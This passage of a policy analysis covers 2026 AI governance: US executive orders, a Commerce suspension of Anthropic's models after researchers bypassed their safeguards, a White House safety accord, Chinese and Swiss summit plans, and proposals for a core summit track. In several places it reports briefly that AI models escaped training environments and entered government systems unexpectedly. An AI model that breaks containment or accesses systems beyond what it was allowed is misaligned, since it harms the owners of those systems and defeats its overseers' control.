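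Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, explained why the US government wants no global governance of AI. In his speech, which the White House published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that AI rules must be local because they have to fit the needs of particular people, and that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He also warned that officials could use safety as an excuse for centralised control, which might end in tyranny.

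Kratsios called the summits' shift from safety to action and then to impact "clearly a positive development", but he complained that the change might be only cosmetic and that too many international forums still had an "atmosphere of fear". The people who called the summits trade fairs wanted more talk about severe risk, while the US government wanted less. So if decisions on safety have moved to Washington, the US government cannot have taken them over because it was disappointed with the trade fairs.

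Leicht explains why other countries cannot force the United States and China to agree to limits on AI. But his argument does not show that the two will set any limits themselves, since a government with all the leverage can also choose to do nothing.

### Early access for the government

American officials were already testing some unreleased models by the time of the Paris summit. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed American AI safety institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Tanner and colleagues report that it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

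President Trump then signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a procedure that works roughly as follows:

1. The agencies develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models cross it. These are "covered frontier models".
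3. The developer of such a model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure before others get it.

The developer can refuse to take part. The order also states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier outline had given the government 90 days, and concludes that the administration wanted to see advanced models without having to approve them.

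The order covers cyberattacks but not biological weapons or loss of control, which are also on the Bletchley Park list. It decides very little even on cyberattacks. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order gives no purpose for the 30 days of access beyond identifying covered models, and that it is unclear whether CAISI's testers will be involved. The order gives officials no power to delay a model's release, even if they discover during the 30 days that it is dangerous.

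Outsiders also have trouble finding out what the companies agreed to. On 9 September a group of advocates wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework behind the order. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the framework is voluntary but argues that it must be public. There is good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since they could help attackers, but it is harder to justify hiding the rules on who gets access and when.

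The US government is also a large customer of the companies it is checking. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that eight AI companies agreed in May to provide their technology for the military's classified networks. Tanner and colleagues note that the directive, a national security memorandum of 5 June, orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A company might therefore lose government contracts for being too cautious, which is awkward for a government that is also meant to judge whether models are safe.

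### The order that took Anthropic's models offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, which a US official confirmed, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

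The letter used export controls, which normally stop companies from sending sensitive technology abroad. It required Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern, but it learned more over the next two weeks. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found weaker ones could do the same. This is a company's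 account of its own product, though Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision, as Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports. Anthropic also made the government four promises:

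- earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both;
- quick warnings about serious misuse or ways round the safeguards;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Washington put pressure on OpenAI as well as Anthropic, asking OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

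This is the best evidence for the leverage argument. Ten days after saying its executive order gave it no power to license models, the government used another power that took effect within hours. Other developers will have noticed that a competitor lost its best product for 18 days, and a "voluntary" request for early access must now seem less optional to them.

As a safety measure, however, the order was crude. It restricted foreigners but in principle let Americans keep using the same models, although an American criminal can break into a hospital's computers as well as a foreign one can. On its face, the ban on "any foreign national" also covered the British testers at Britain's AI Security Institute, which had worked with Anthropic to test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

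Anthropic wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair, open procedure based on technical evidence. The 12 June letter created no such general rule, so other companies could not tell from it what would get a model banned.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies met at the White House and agreed to what Duball calls the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The six companies that signed were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI. All six had joined the Seoul commitments, counting xAI for SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in Seoul, did not sign this one.

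According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the accord has four layers: controls on the models, a team inside the company to monitor them, independent audits, and oversight by the board. It had no deadlines at first. The companies agreed on some deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

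| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | End of December 2026 |
| Appoint an auditor from outside the company | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical controls on its models | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Have independent board members check compliance, if possible | End of January 2027 |

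The White House says the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had accessed systems in such ways in July, so the accord deals with loss of control at least in the form that had already happened.

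It goes further on checking than the Seoul commitments did. But the companies choose their own auditors, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The minimum standards they need to audit against are not due until a month after the hiring deadline. Those standards are internal, so there may be six different sets. The announced terms also contain no equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop.

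The accord is only "morally binding", though Free Press Journal mentions that federal legislation could follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also supported a rapid expansion of data centres despite nearby residents' concerns. As in Seoul, companies could make safety promises and do business at the same event.

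The task force may matter more than the accord. It is officially called the Super Intelligence Force, because Trump had told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order did not change the legal definitions, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. At the December meeting, officials and companies also discussed AI companies' recent discoveries that affect cryptography, and repeated the government's view that these posed no immediate and widespread threat. A summit with a hundred delegations cannot hold this kind of conversation about a live danger. But all the companies and officials at the meeting were American.

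### Pax Silica

The United States leads international groups on AI, but it has not used them for safety. The most developed is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of computer chips, rare earths and other things AI depends on. Its founding declaration is not binding. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24, according to Tanner and colleagues. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement there in favour of AI for economic growth.

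The National (2026) lists "trustworthy systems" among the group's aims, alongside reliable supply chains and economic value. This is the stated aim closest to safety, but "trustworthy" here can easily mean that a chip has no hidden back door. The group's first practical project fits that reading, since it is a system for recording where chips and minerals come from and moving them through customs faster, starting with a pilot in Panama.

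Pax Silica could still become important for safety, because frontier models need enormous numbers of advanced chips, and a group that controlled the supply could in principle sell only to developers who accepted safety rules. The coalition that Amodei suggested in Évian would have combined chip supply with safety. Pax Silica's members have so far agreed to protect the supply from rivals and disruption, which they can do without agreeing on how dangerous the models are.

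The Americans took a similar position in the G20. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026), issued in North Carolina on 2 September, opens by promising a new era of industry, then covers productivity, factories and small businesses.

### China's new organisation

China has been building its own international body. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. That autumn, President Xi Jinping promoted the idea at the summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. The United States skipped the summit's leaders' session. At the next Shanghai conference, from 17 to 20 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the organisation. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

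Tanner and colleagues report that Chinese officials describe the new organisation as a platform for countries to deepen their cooperation on innovation. Security comes up in a separate document from the same conference, an action plan by China's economic planning agency, which lists "security governance" as one of eight areas, alongside others such as computing and open ecosystems. Chinese officials may well be serious about security, since their country nominated an expert to the International AI Safety Report and its scientists helped write the Singapore research agenda. But they present the new organisation's main purpose as helping members get and use AI.

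Many governments want that help, as their priorities at the UN's Global Dialogue showed. Less than two weeks before the signing in Shanghai, China told the Dialogue that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. The organisation is compatible with that position if it leaves rules to the UN and concentrates on development, but not if it begins to set its own standards. Tanner and colleagues seem to expect it to set standards, since they see it as part of an alternative institutional structure.

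China's proposal for a new body came five months after the Paris summit, so it could have been a response to it. Founding one is also what Morse and Keohane call competitive regime creation. But China had no obvious quarrel with the summits, since it signed the declarations in both Paris and New Delhi. The Shanghai conference was commercial too, and its organisers promised over 140 forums and more than 300 product launches.

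### Talks between the two governments

An agreement on frontier AI between the United States and China would cover nearly all the leading developers. The two governments had already spoken about the risks before the Paris summit. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and when Presidents Biden and Xi met that November, they agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

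Hiscott and Hendrycks describe Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026 as the beginning of a dialogue on AI. The July break-ins by American models had given both governments reason to worry. An AI agent that escapes its developer's control could enter a Chinese network as easily as an American one, and the victim might mistake it for a deliberate attack.

Agreeing on limits would be much harder than beginning a dialogue, because each side would need to know what the other was training. Officials could start with something easier, such as a way to warn each other quickly when a model escapes control. That alone would do more to address severe risk than anything Pax Silica or the Shanghai organisation has attempted.

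Washington and Beijing made their decisions separately in 2026. Each governed its own companies and recruited partners, which joined mainly for chips, growth and technology.

### What two capitals cannot settle

National measures stop at the border, but AI models and the harm they do often cross it. The US government could suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 through a Commerce Department letter, but it could not do the same with Kimi K2.7, a Chinese developer's model that Anthropic found could also reproduce the supposedly dangerous result. Similarly, an agent from OpenAI, an American company, harmed the Australian government by getting into the country's health statistics, and Australia had no vote on the executive order or the accord.

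Officials outside Washington and Beijing also make rules for AI companies. California has SB 53, and the EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, though the EU has just delayed its rules for high-risk uses by 16 months. Neither California nor the EU can stop a developer elsewhere from building a model, but a developer that wants European customers has to take the Act into account.

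The middle powers' best answer to Leicht is that American AI companies need customers abroad, and so have a reason to listen to the governments that regulate those markets. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that about a billion people use the leading American AI platforms, more than three quarters of them outside the United States. Leicht replies that buyers are strong only while sellers are looking for customers. He expects countries to compete for access as demand grows and computing power becomes scarce, and those that turned down deals earlier may get access last.

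The middle powers have become more anxious about this since Trump threatened to take Greenland by force. Perrigo found many delegates in New Delhi discussing their dependence on American technology, and the ban on foreigners four months later can only have made them more anxious. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that dependence on American or Chinese AI would expose a country's economy, culture and politics to decisions made elsewhere. It advises these countries not to try to do everything themselves, but says they need some capacity of their own.

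In February Leicht assumed that middle powers could not build frontier AI. He has since made a bolder proposal, that a group of allied democracies build it together for around $500 billion over four years, according to Tom Reed's introduction to an interview with him. That is less than the nearly $700 billion that, by Kratsios's figures, the four biggest American AI companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026 alone. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, suggests a cheaper plan, in which middle powers pool the advantages they already have and use them to bargain for access to American models. The Netherlands, for example, is home to the only company that makes the machines for the most advanced chips. Members would also lose less money under this plan if the coalition fell apart.

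Both plans aim to obtain frontier AI, and neither would necessarily make it safer. If a coalition built a successful model, it would add another competitor to a race that several company heads already want to slow. A coalition that bargained well could demand safety measures, such as letting foreign institutes test models before release. But governments afraid of losing access will be tempted to use their bargaining power only to secure it. The Paris Call is the main case of middle powers organising around severe risk, but neither the United States nor China signed it, so neither government has even a moral obligation to follow it.

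### The four tests

| | Executive Order 14409 | Order on Anthropic's models | White House accord | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk on the agenda | In part: hacking only | In part: hacking only | In part: models that enter systems unexpectedly | Not its main purpose |
| Attendance | US agencies and any developer that takes part | US government and one company | US government and six American companies | China and other signatories, 29 in all |
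| Specific commitments | None from companies | Four promises by Anthropic afterwards | Yes, with deadlines in December and January | An agreement to set up the organisation |
| Checking | Government can examine a model if the developer agrees | Government researchers tested the safeguards | External auditors, hired by the companies | None yet |

The accord comes closest to matching Seoul on commitments, and if the auditors do their work, it will pass the fourth test more fully than any summit has. It fails on attendance because it includes no foreign government and no Chinese company. Pax Silica would score zero on severe risk. The talks between Trump and Xi included the right two governments, and whether they pass the other tests depends on how officials follow up.

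The US measures of 2026 all came after the Paris summit, but Washington has been making decisions about American AI companies since before the summits began. In July 2023, four months before Bletchley Park, seven AI companies promised the Biden White House that they would have outsiders test their models before release. Biden's executive order that October required the developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results, until Trump revoked it. Promises with an outside auditor are newer, and they followed the July break-ins and the public calls from company heads to slow down. In New Delhi, the US government's only stated complaint about the summits was that they still focused too much on risk.

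## Could safety return to the summits?

Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The official plans mention the safe use of AI but not cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. Swiss members of parliament are pressing their government to put severe risk on the agenda, and a group of researchers proposed in January 2025 how to protect the subject at every summit, whoever hosts it. If either effort succeeds, safety talks may not need another forum, and those that moved could come back.

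### What Switzerland has announced

President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi in February 2026 that Switzerland was ready to host the 2027 summit. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo (2026).

The theme for the Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss government has set two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI" (Federal Council, 2026).

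The word "use" in the theme could limit the summit's scope, because some of the worst dangers arise while a company is still building a model, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of their training environment. However, the wording varies between accounts. ICTjournal's French-language article *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) mentions the development of AI as well as its use, but leaves out "safe". The official page, *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, adds that the framework should stay open to new developments. The organisers could therefore add severe risk without changing the theme.

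Their statements up to the summer focused on other issues. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, announced the summit's dates at the UN's Global Dialogue in July. The threats he named there were arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He also said Switzerland would use the summit to press for developing countries' participation.

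Thomas Schneider, a senior official at the communications office, said in *Geneva as a stage* (2026), an interview with the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), that a small country cannot impose solutions on others, so the organisers will concentrate on topics with a chance of "the broadest possible consensus". This is honest, but India used the same approach to collect a record number of signatures for a declaration that did not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

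The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate for the summit. Gianotti, a physicist, ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. She will help to shape the summit's focus, recruit senior participants and encourage initiatives that could come out of it. She has more experience than most people in getting many governments to fund science jointly, but her job is to carry out objectives the government has already set.

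### A cheap summit next to a big one

The Swiss government expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs. Britain spent about 43 million on Bletchley Park and France about 11 million on Paris, according to *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of internal papers by the Swiss communications and foreign ministries (UVEK and EDA) released under the freedom of information law.

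To save money, the ministries proposed a meeting of ministers, because security for heads of government would cost several million francs more. They admitted that this would attract less attention, but pointed out that Seoul had also been a ministers' meeting. Leaders took part in Seoul only by video, and it still produced the companies' safety commitments, so a summit can achieve something without leaders in the room.

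The other saving comes from the ITU, which can provide the side programme while Switzerland pays only for the core summit. The ministries expected the ITU's AI for Good summit to run in Geneva from 21 to 25 June 2027, so the two events should overlap, and the Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* lists them as running side by side. Many of the right people will already be in the city.

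This arrangement might separate the talks from the trade fair more or less by accident. In New Delhi, the host government was responsible for both the diplomacy and a huge exhibition. In Geneva, companies could exhibit at the ITU's event while ministers met separately. That would remove one distraction, but ministers would still have to want to discuss severe risk.

Switzerland also hopes to gain from hosting. UVEK and EDA wanted to show off Swiss AI research and encourage Swiss firms to use the technology. Rösti told a business audience in September that the most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects, as Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reports. The business association behind that event, digitalswitzerland, says in *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit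 2027 in Geneva* that it hopes the summit will present the country as "a trustworthy hub for AI investments". France and India had similar hopes for their summits.

But the ministries had another motive that neither France nor India shared. They worried that UN headquarters was trying to move digital policy from Geneva to New York, and that cities in the Gulf and elsewhere in Europe were courting international organisations. A host that wants to be the place where countries govern AI benefits much more from a summit that creates lasting institutions than from one that produces an investment total.

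Before the government's final decision, cantons, companies, foundations, universities and others had promised the ministries 2.5 million francs toward the summit, about two fifths of its current estimated cost. IBM, one of the companies that had expressed an interest in taking part, also signed the Seoul commitments, so organizers who took those commitments seriously would have to ask IBM about them. The Federal Council has ruled that sponsors will not influence the summit's direction, agenda or political outcomes. That should prevent companies from buying a place on the agenda, but ministers could still want to please investors.

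### Pressure from the Swiss parliament

In the spring, few people in Switzerland seemed to be asking for a summit on severe risk. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) summarises 55 written submissions and a round table held on 1 April. Contributors were tired of declarations and wanted things people could use afterwards, such as audit templates or tools for small businesses. The organisers concluded that the summit should be neither a treaty process nor "a showcase for national prestige alone".

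Two subjects stood out in this consultation: digital infrastructure that does not depend on a few dominant companies, and AI's effect on security, humanitarian law and human rights, especially in war. Many respondents asked for compatible ways of evaluating safety in different countries, but severe risk from frontier models was not a leading theme. The organisers warn that the sample is not representative. Some people in Geneva would be glad to stop discussing severe risk. Digital Watch hopes, in *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI*, that the summit will end "polarised debates about doom or blind acceleration".

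By the autumn, however, members of parliament from every group wanted the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the summit, as Schurter (2026) reports in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*. Thirty members of the two chambers also formed a group on AI, according to Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026).

The government has answered two motions on the summit in opposite ways. Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 colleagues wanted the government to use the Geneva summit to start work on a legally binding international agreement on severe risks from the most capable AI. In November the government opposed the motion, although it partly shared the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

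It supports the other motion, which has backers in all the parliamentary groups and asks for a more ambitious summit and the money to pay for it. One of those backers, the Green politician Gerhard Andrey, writes in the column *Parldigi direkt* (Andrey, 2026) that the government hesitated at first but has since become keen on the idea. He wants an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, like those for nuclear energy and large banks. He also wants independent testing, because developers still largely test their own models.

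The two answers are consistent if the government is willing to discuss severe risk in Geneva but not to promise a treaty. That may be sensible, since the United States rejects global governance of AI and might stay away from a meeting whose stated goal is a treaty. Parliament could still insist, because the government has to carry out a motion that both chambers adopt, but there is little time before June.

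Andrey has an interest in calling his motion a success, and the official programme had not changed by early December. Still, this is the best sign so far that severe risk could return to a summit's agenda, and the pressure comes from the host country's politicians.

### The Oxford proposal

Swiss politicians can change only their own summit. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028 and choose the agenda. It has little reason to begin by asking who kept their promises, because it has a lot of money in AI, including the financing it offered for French data centres, and one of its developers missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework.

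In a January 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues proposed solving this problem by taking some decisions away from the host. The 30 authors include Robert Trager, Yoshua Bengio, researchers at Google DeepMind and several Chinese academics. They also include Duncan Snidal and Julia Morse, who had both written on how governments choose between international bodies. Not every author agreed with every recommendation.

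The most important recommendation is to split the summit into two tracks. A core track would deal with the most advanced AI, and a broad track would cover how AI can serve the public. Countries would qualify for the core track through their AI industry, their experts, their legal authority over leading developers or their experience of regulation. The memo suggests fifteen countries and the EU:

- from Asia and the Pacific, Australia, China, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea;
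- from Europe, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain;
- from elsewhere, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and the United States.

The leading AI companies would also take part, as observers if governments wanted to keep membership for themselves. The core members would set their own agenda and focus on it when negotiating political declarations. The host would choose the topics for the broad track and could invite as many countries as it liked. India could have held its exhibition and its sessions on farming while the core group still discussed biological weapons.

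The proposal would also create a small permanent team to carry knowledge from one summit to the next, working alongside staff from each host. The past, current and next hosts would plan together, and core members would choose hosts two years ahead from countries that applied. Between summits, officials and technical experts would meet to check progress on earlier promises.

| Proposal | How it would limit a host's commercial interests | Position in July 2026 |
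|---|---|---|
| Core track on advanced AI | The host could not drop severe risk to make room for business | Not adopted |
| Broad track run by the host | The host could promote its industry without taking over the whole summit | Paris and New Delhi were broad, but had no core track |
| Lasting secretariat | Staff would remind each new host what companies and governments had promised | Still improvised by each host |
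| Hosts chosen early, planning together | One government would have less freedom to start again from nothing | Partly: hosts named up to 2028 |
| Meetings between summits | Work on promises would continue even if the next host lost interest | Not adopted |

The last column follows from the update that Velasco and colleagues published in July 2026. They found that the summit series had grown and become more international, but still depended on informal arrangements and the host's preferred agenda. They again argued for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, a shared agenda and technical meetings. They did not want growing public involvement to detract from steady work on frontier AI.

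Even the early choice of hosts depends little on formal rules. UVEK and EDA describe an informal group of three consecutive hosts but no official procedure for becoming a host. Rösti made Switzerland's interest known at Bletchley Park and again in Paris, and Swiss officials then built relations with the Indian organisers. Under the memo's rules, only members of the core track could host. The suggested list includes the United Arab Emirates but not Switzerland, although the memo also favours neutral venues that both great powers would be willing to visit.

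Another weakness of the proposal is that it would let hosts keep "final authority over their summit's deliverables". A core group could spend two days on loss of control, and the host could still publish a declaration that did not mention it. Velasco and colleagues probably left hosts this power because they feared that too many rules would destroy the political enthusiasm that made the early summits work. But the core track will protect safety only if its members can publish their conclusions without the host's permission.

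### What are the summits for?

Lucia Velasco had made a simpler argument earlier, for the research organisation GovAI. Velasco argued that the summits needed a niche in a crowded calendar, and should define it by including companies and civil society, focusing mainly on advanced AI, and tying their agenda closely to the work of the AI safety institutes.

The reasoning was mostly practical. Senior people cannot prepare properly for five different subjects at one meeting, so they will neglect some. Promises on unrelated topics pile up from summit to summit until nobody can keep track of them. A poorer host can build on the last summit only if the subject stays the same. Velasco wanted a plan covering three to five years and working groups that continued from one host to the next.

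The GovAI article treats other subjects mainly as a distraction from the summits' purpose. The later memo's two-track plan gives them a place of their own, perhaps because the French had already shown how much hosts wanted one. The memo's plan is more realistic about hosts, but the GovAI article's narrower focus gives governments a better reason to come, because many other meetings already discuss AI for development.

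Velasco imagined the summits as the place where the safety institutes would agree on research, share data and prepare joint responses to new dangers, but the institutes' network now meets alongside machine learning conferences. The memo had already warned that relying too heavily on the network could put off China, which is not a member.

The focus on advanced AI is also less distinctive than it was when Velasco wrote. By the end of 2026, G7 ministers, the Security Council and the signatories of the Paris Call had all discussed loss of control. Unlike the Bletchley Park summit, none of these meetings brought together the American and Chinese governments and the heads of the AI companies. The summits' strongest remaining advantage is therefore the mix of people they can invite, which a core track would have to preserve.

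### Is a weak series worth keeping?

A governance expert told Transformer that after a disaster, people would be grateful for the summits. This is a modest claim, since it only requires the series to exist. Transformer's description of this as "a depressingly low bar" is fair, but keeping the summits going may still be worthwhile.

The G20 is the best precedent. It began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bankers, and few people outside finance paid it much attention. During the 2008 financial crisis, governments turned the existing group into a leaders' summit within weeks of the worst bank failures, without needing to argue for months about which countries to invite.

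This would be harder to repeat at the AI summits. The G20 had a stable membership, and its officials had met every year and knew one another. The AI summits have no such core group, and the New Delhi and Geneva summits are sixteen months apart.

The events of July 2026 tested this idea on a small scale. Governments wanted to talk about the break-ins by AI models, and they did so at the Security Council, the G7 and Macron's meeting in Paris. The next AI summit was still eleven months away. The break-ins were much less serious than the disaster the expert had in mind, so governments may behave differently after something worse. But a summit held once a year is not much use in an emergency. To serve as a standby forum, the summits would need at least the permanent team and the meetings between summits that Velasco and colleagues proposed.

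Keeping the series also has a drawback, because a summit with a reassuring name can give the impression that someone is dealing with the problem. Ministers who have just been to Geneva may feel they have done enough international work on AI for the year. This is a better reason to give the summit a clear task than to abolish it.

### Would a core track shut out most of the world?

The memo's suggested list includes no African or Latin American country. Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria were all at Bletchley Park, so the core track would be narrower in this respect than the meeting it is meant to recreate. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a non-profit, told Transformer that a flaw of work on AI safety has been its failure to include the global South in the discussion. A core track limited to the memo's list could make that failure permanent.

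More leaders are also interested in the subject than the core track would have seats for. Reich (2026) reports in *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert* that 22 heads of state and government called in September for stricter international oversight of the most capable AI, although critics dismissed their plan as a sham solution.

Velasco answers that some conversations are impossible with everyone present. She told Transformer that it would make no sense to discuss signs of rogue behaviour in a particular model at a particular facility with every country in the world. This is convincing for secret technical details but less so for decisions about how much risk is acceptable, because a pathogen or a rogue AI agent can harm people in countries that build no AI. The members could reduce the problem by reserving seats for each region and promising to warn all governments about serious incidents. The memo's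 criteria are based on who can build or regulate AI, and they could also include who might be harmed by it.

Hosts might object for a different reason, because under the two-track plan they would pay for a summit but give up control of its most important part. The broad track is meant to compensate them, but the core members could also share the bill. If all sixteen split the roughly 5 million francs that Switzerland first budgeted, each would pay just over 300,000. That is a small expense for a government with an AI industry, and the host would then have little reason to object to sharing control.

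### What would bring the companies and both great powers?

The companies might be the easiest to persuade, since their heads asked governments for common standards in Évian. A core track could extend such standards to Chinese developers, which no G7 body can do. To avoid trouble with competition law, each company could make its own promise to governments, as in Seoul.

The US government will not come to a summit to negotiate a treaty or be lectured, but it has been more willing to discuss specific harms, and it cannot restrict Chinese models on its own. A short agenda on how to warn other countries about an escaped model or an AI-assisted attack on a power grid would give Washington something useful without requiring it to accept anyone's authority.

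A core track would give China recognition, since few small groups on frontier AI treat it as an equal. But China tells developing countries that the UN should be the main channel, so joining an exclusive group would look inconsistent. Joining might be easier if the track reported its results to the UN's Global Dialogue, which the memo's call for regular contact with the UN would allow. The June date also avoids another clash with Chinese New Year.

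Both powers could get much of this from each other without fourteen other members present. They are therefore more likely to agree on something small between themselves, such as an emergency contact for AI incidents, and then use a summit to bring in other governments and the companies. In that case, the core track would depend on Washington and Beijing making progress in their talks before June 2027.

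### The four tests

Geneva has not happened yet, so the table can only compare the announced plans with what a core track would offer.

| | Geneva plans, December 2026 | Core track, as proposed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk on the agenda | Not by name; "safe use" is part of one priority | Yes, as the main subject |
| Attendance | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society; ministers in the original plan | Fifteen countries and the EU, including the United States and China, with the leading developers |
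| Specific commitments | None yet; the aim is partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches | Likely, since political declarations would concentrate on this track |
| Checking | None announced | Meetings between summits would follow up promises, without inspections |

The Swiss organisers could bring some safety work back to the summit without adopting the whole Oxford plan. They could hold one closed session on frontier AI for the governments and companies that signed up in Seoul, and ask each company what it has done since. They have several months to arrange it during the preparatory events that BAKOM calls the "Road to Geneva".
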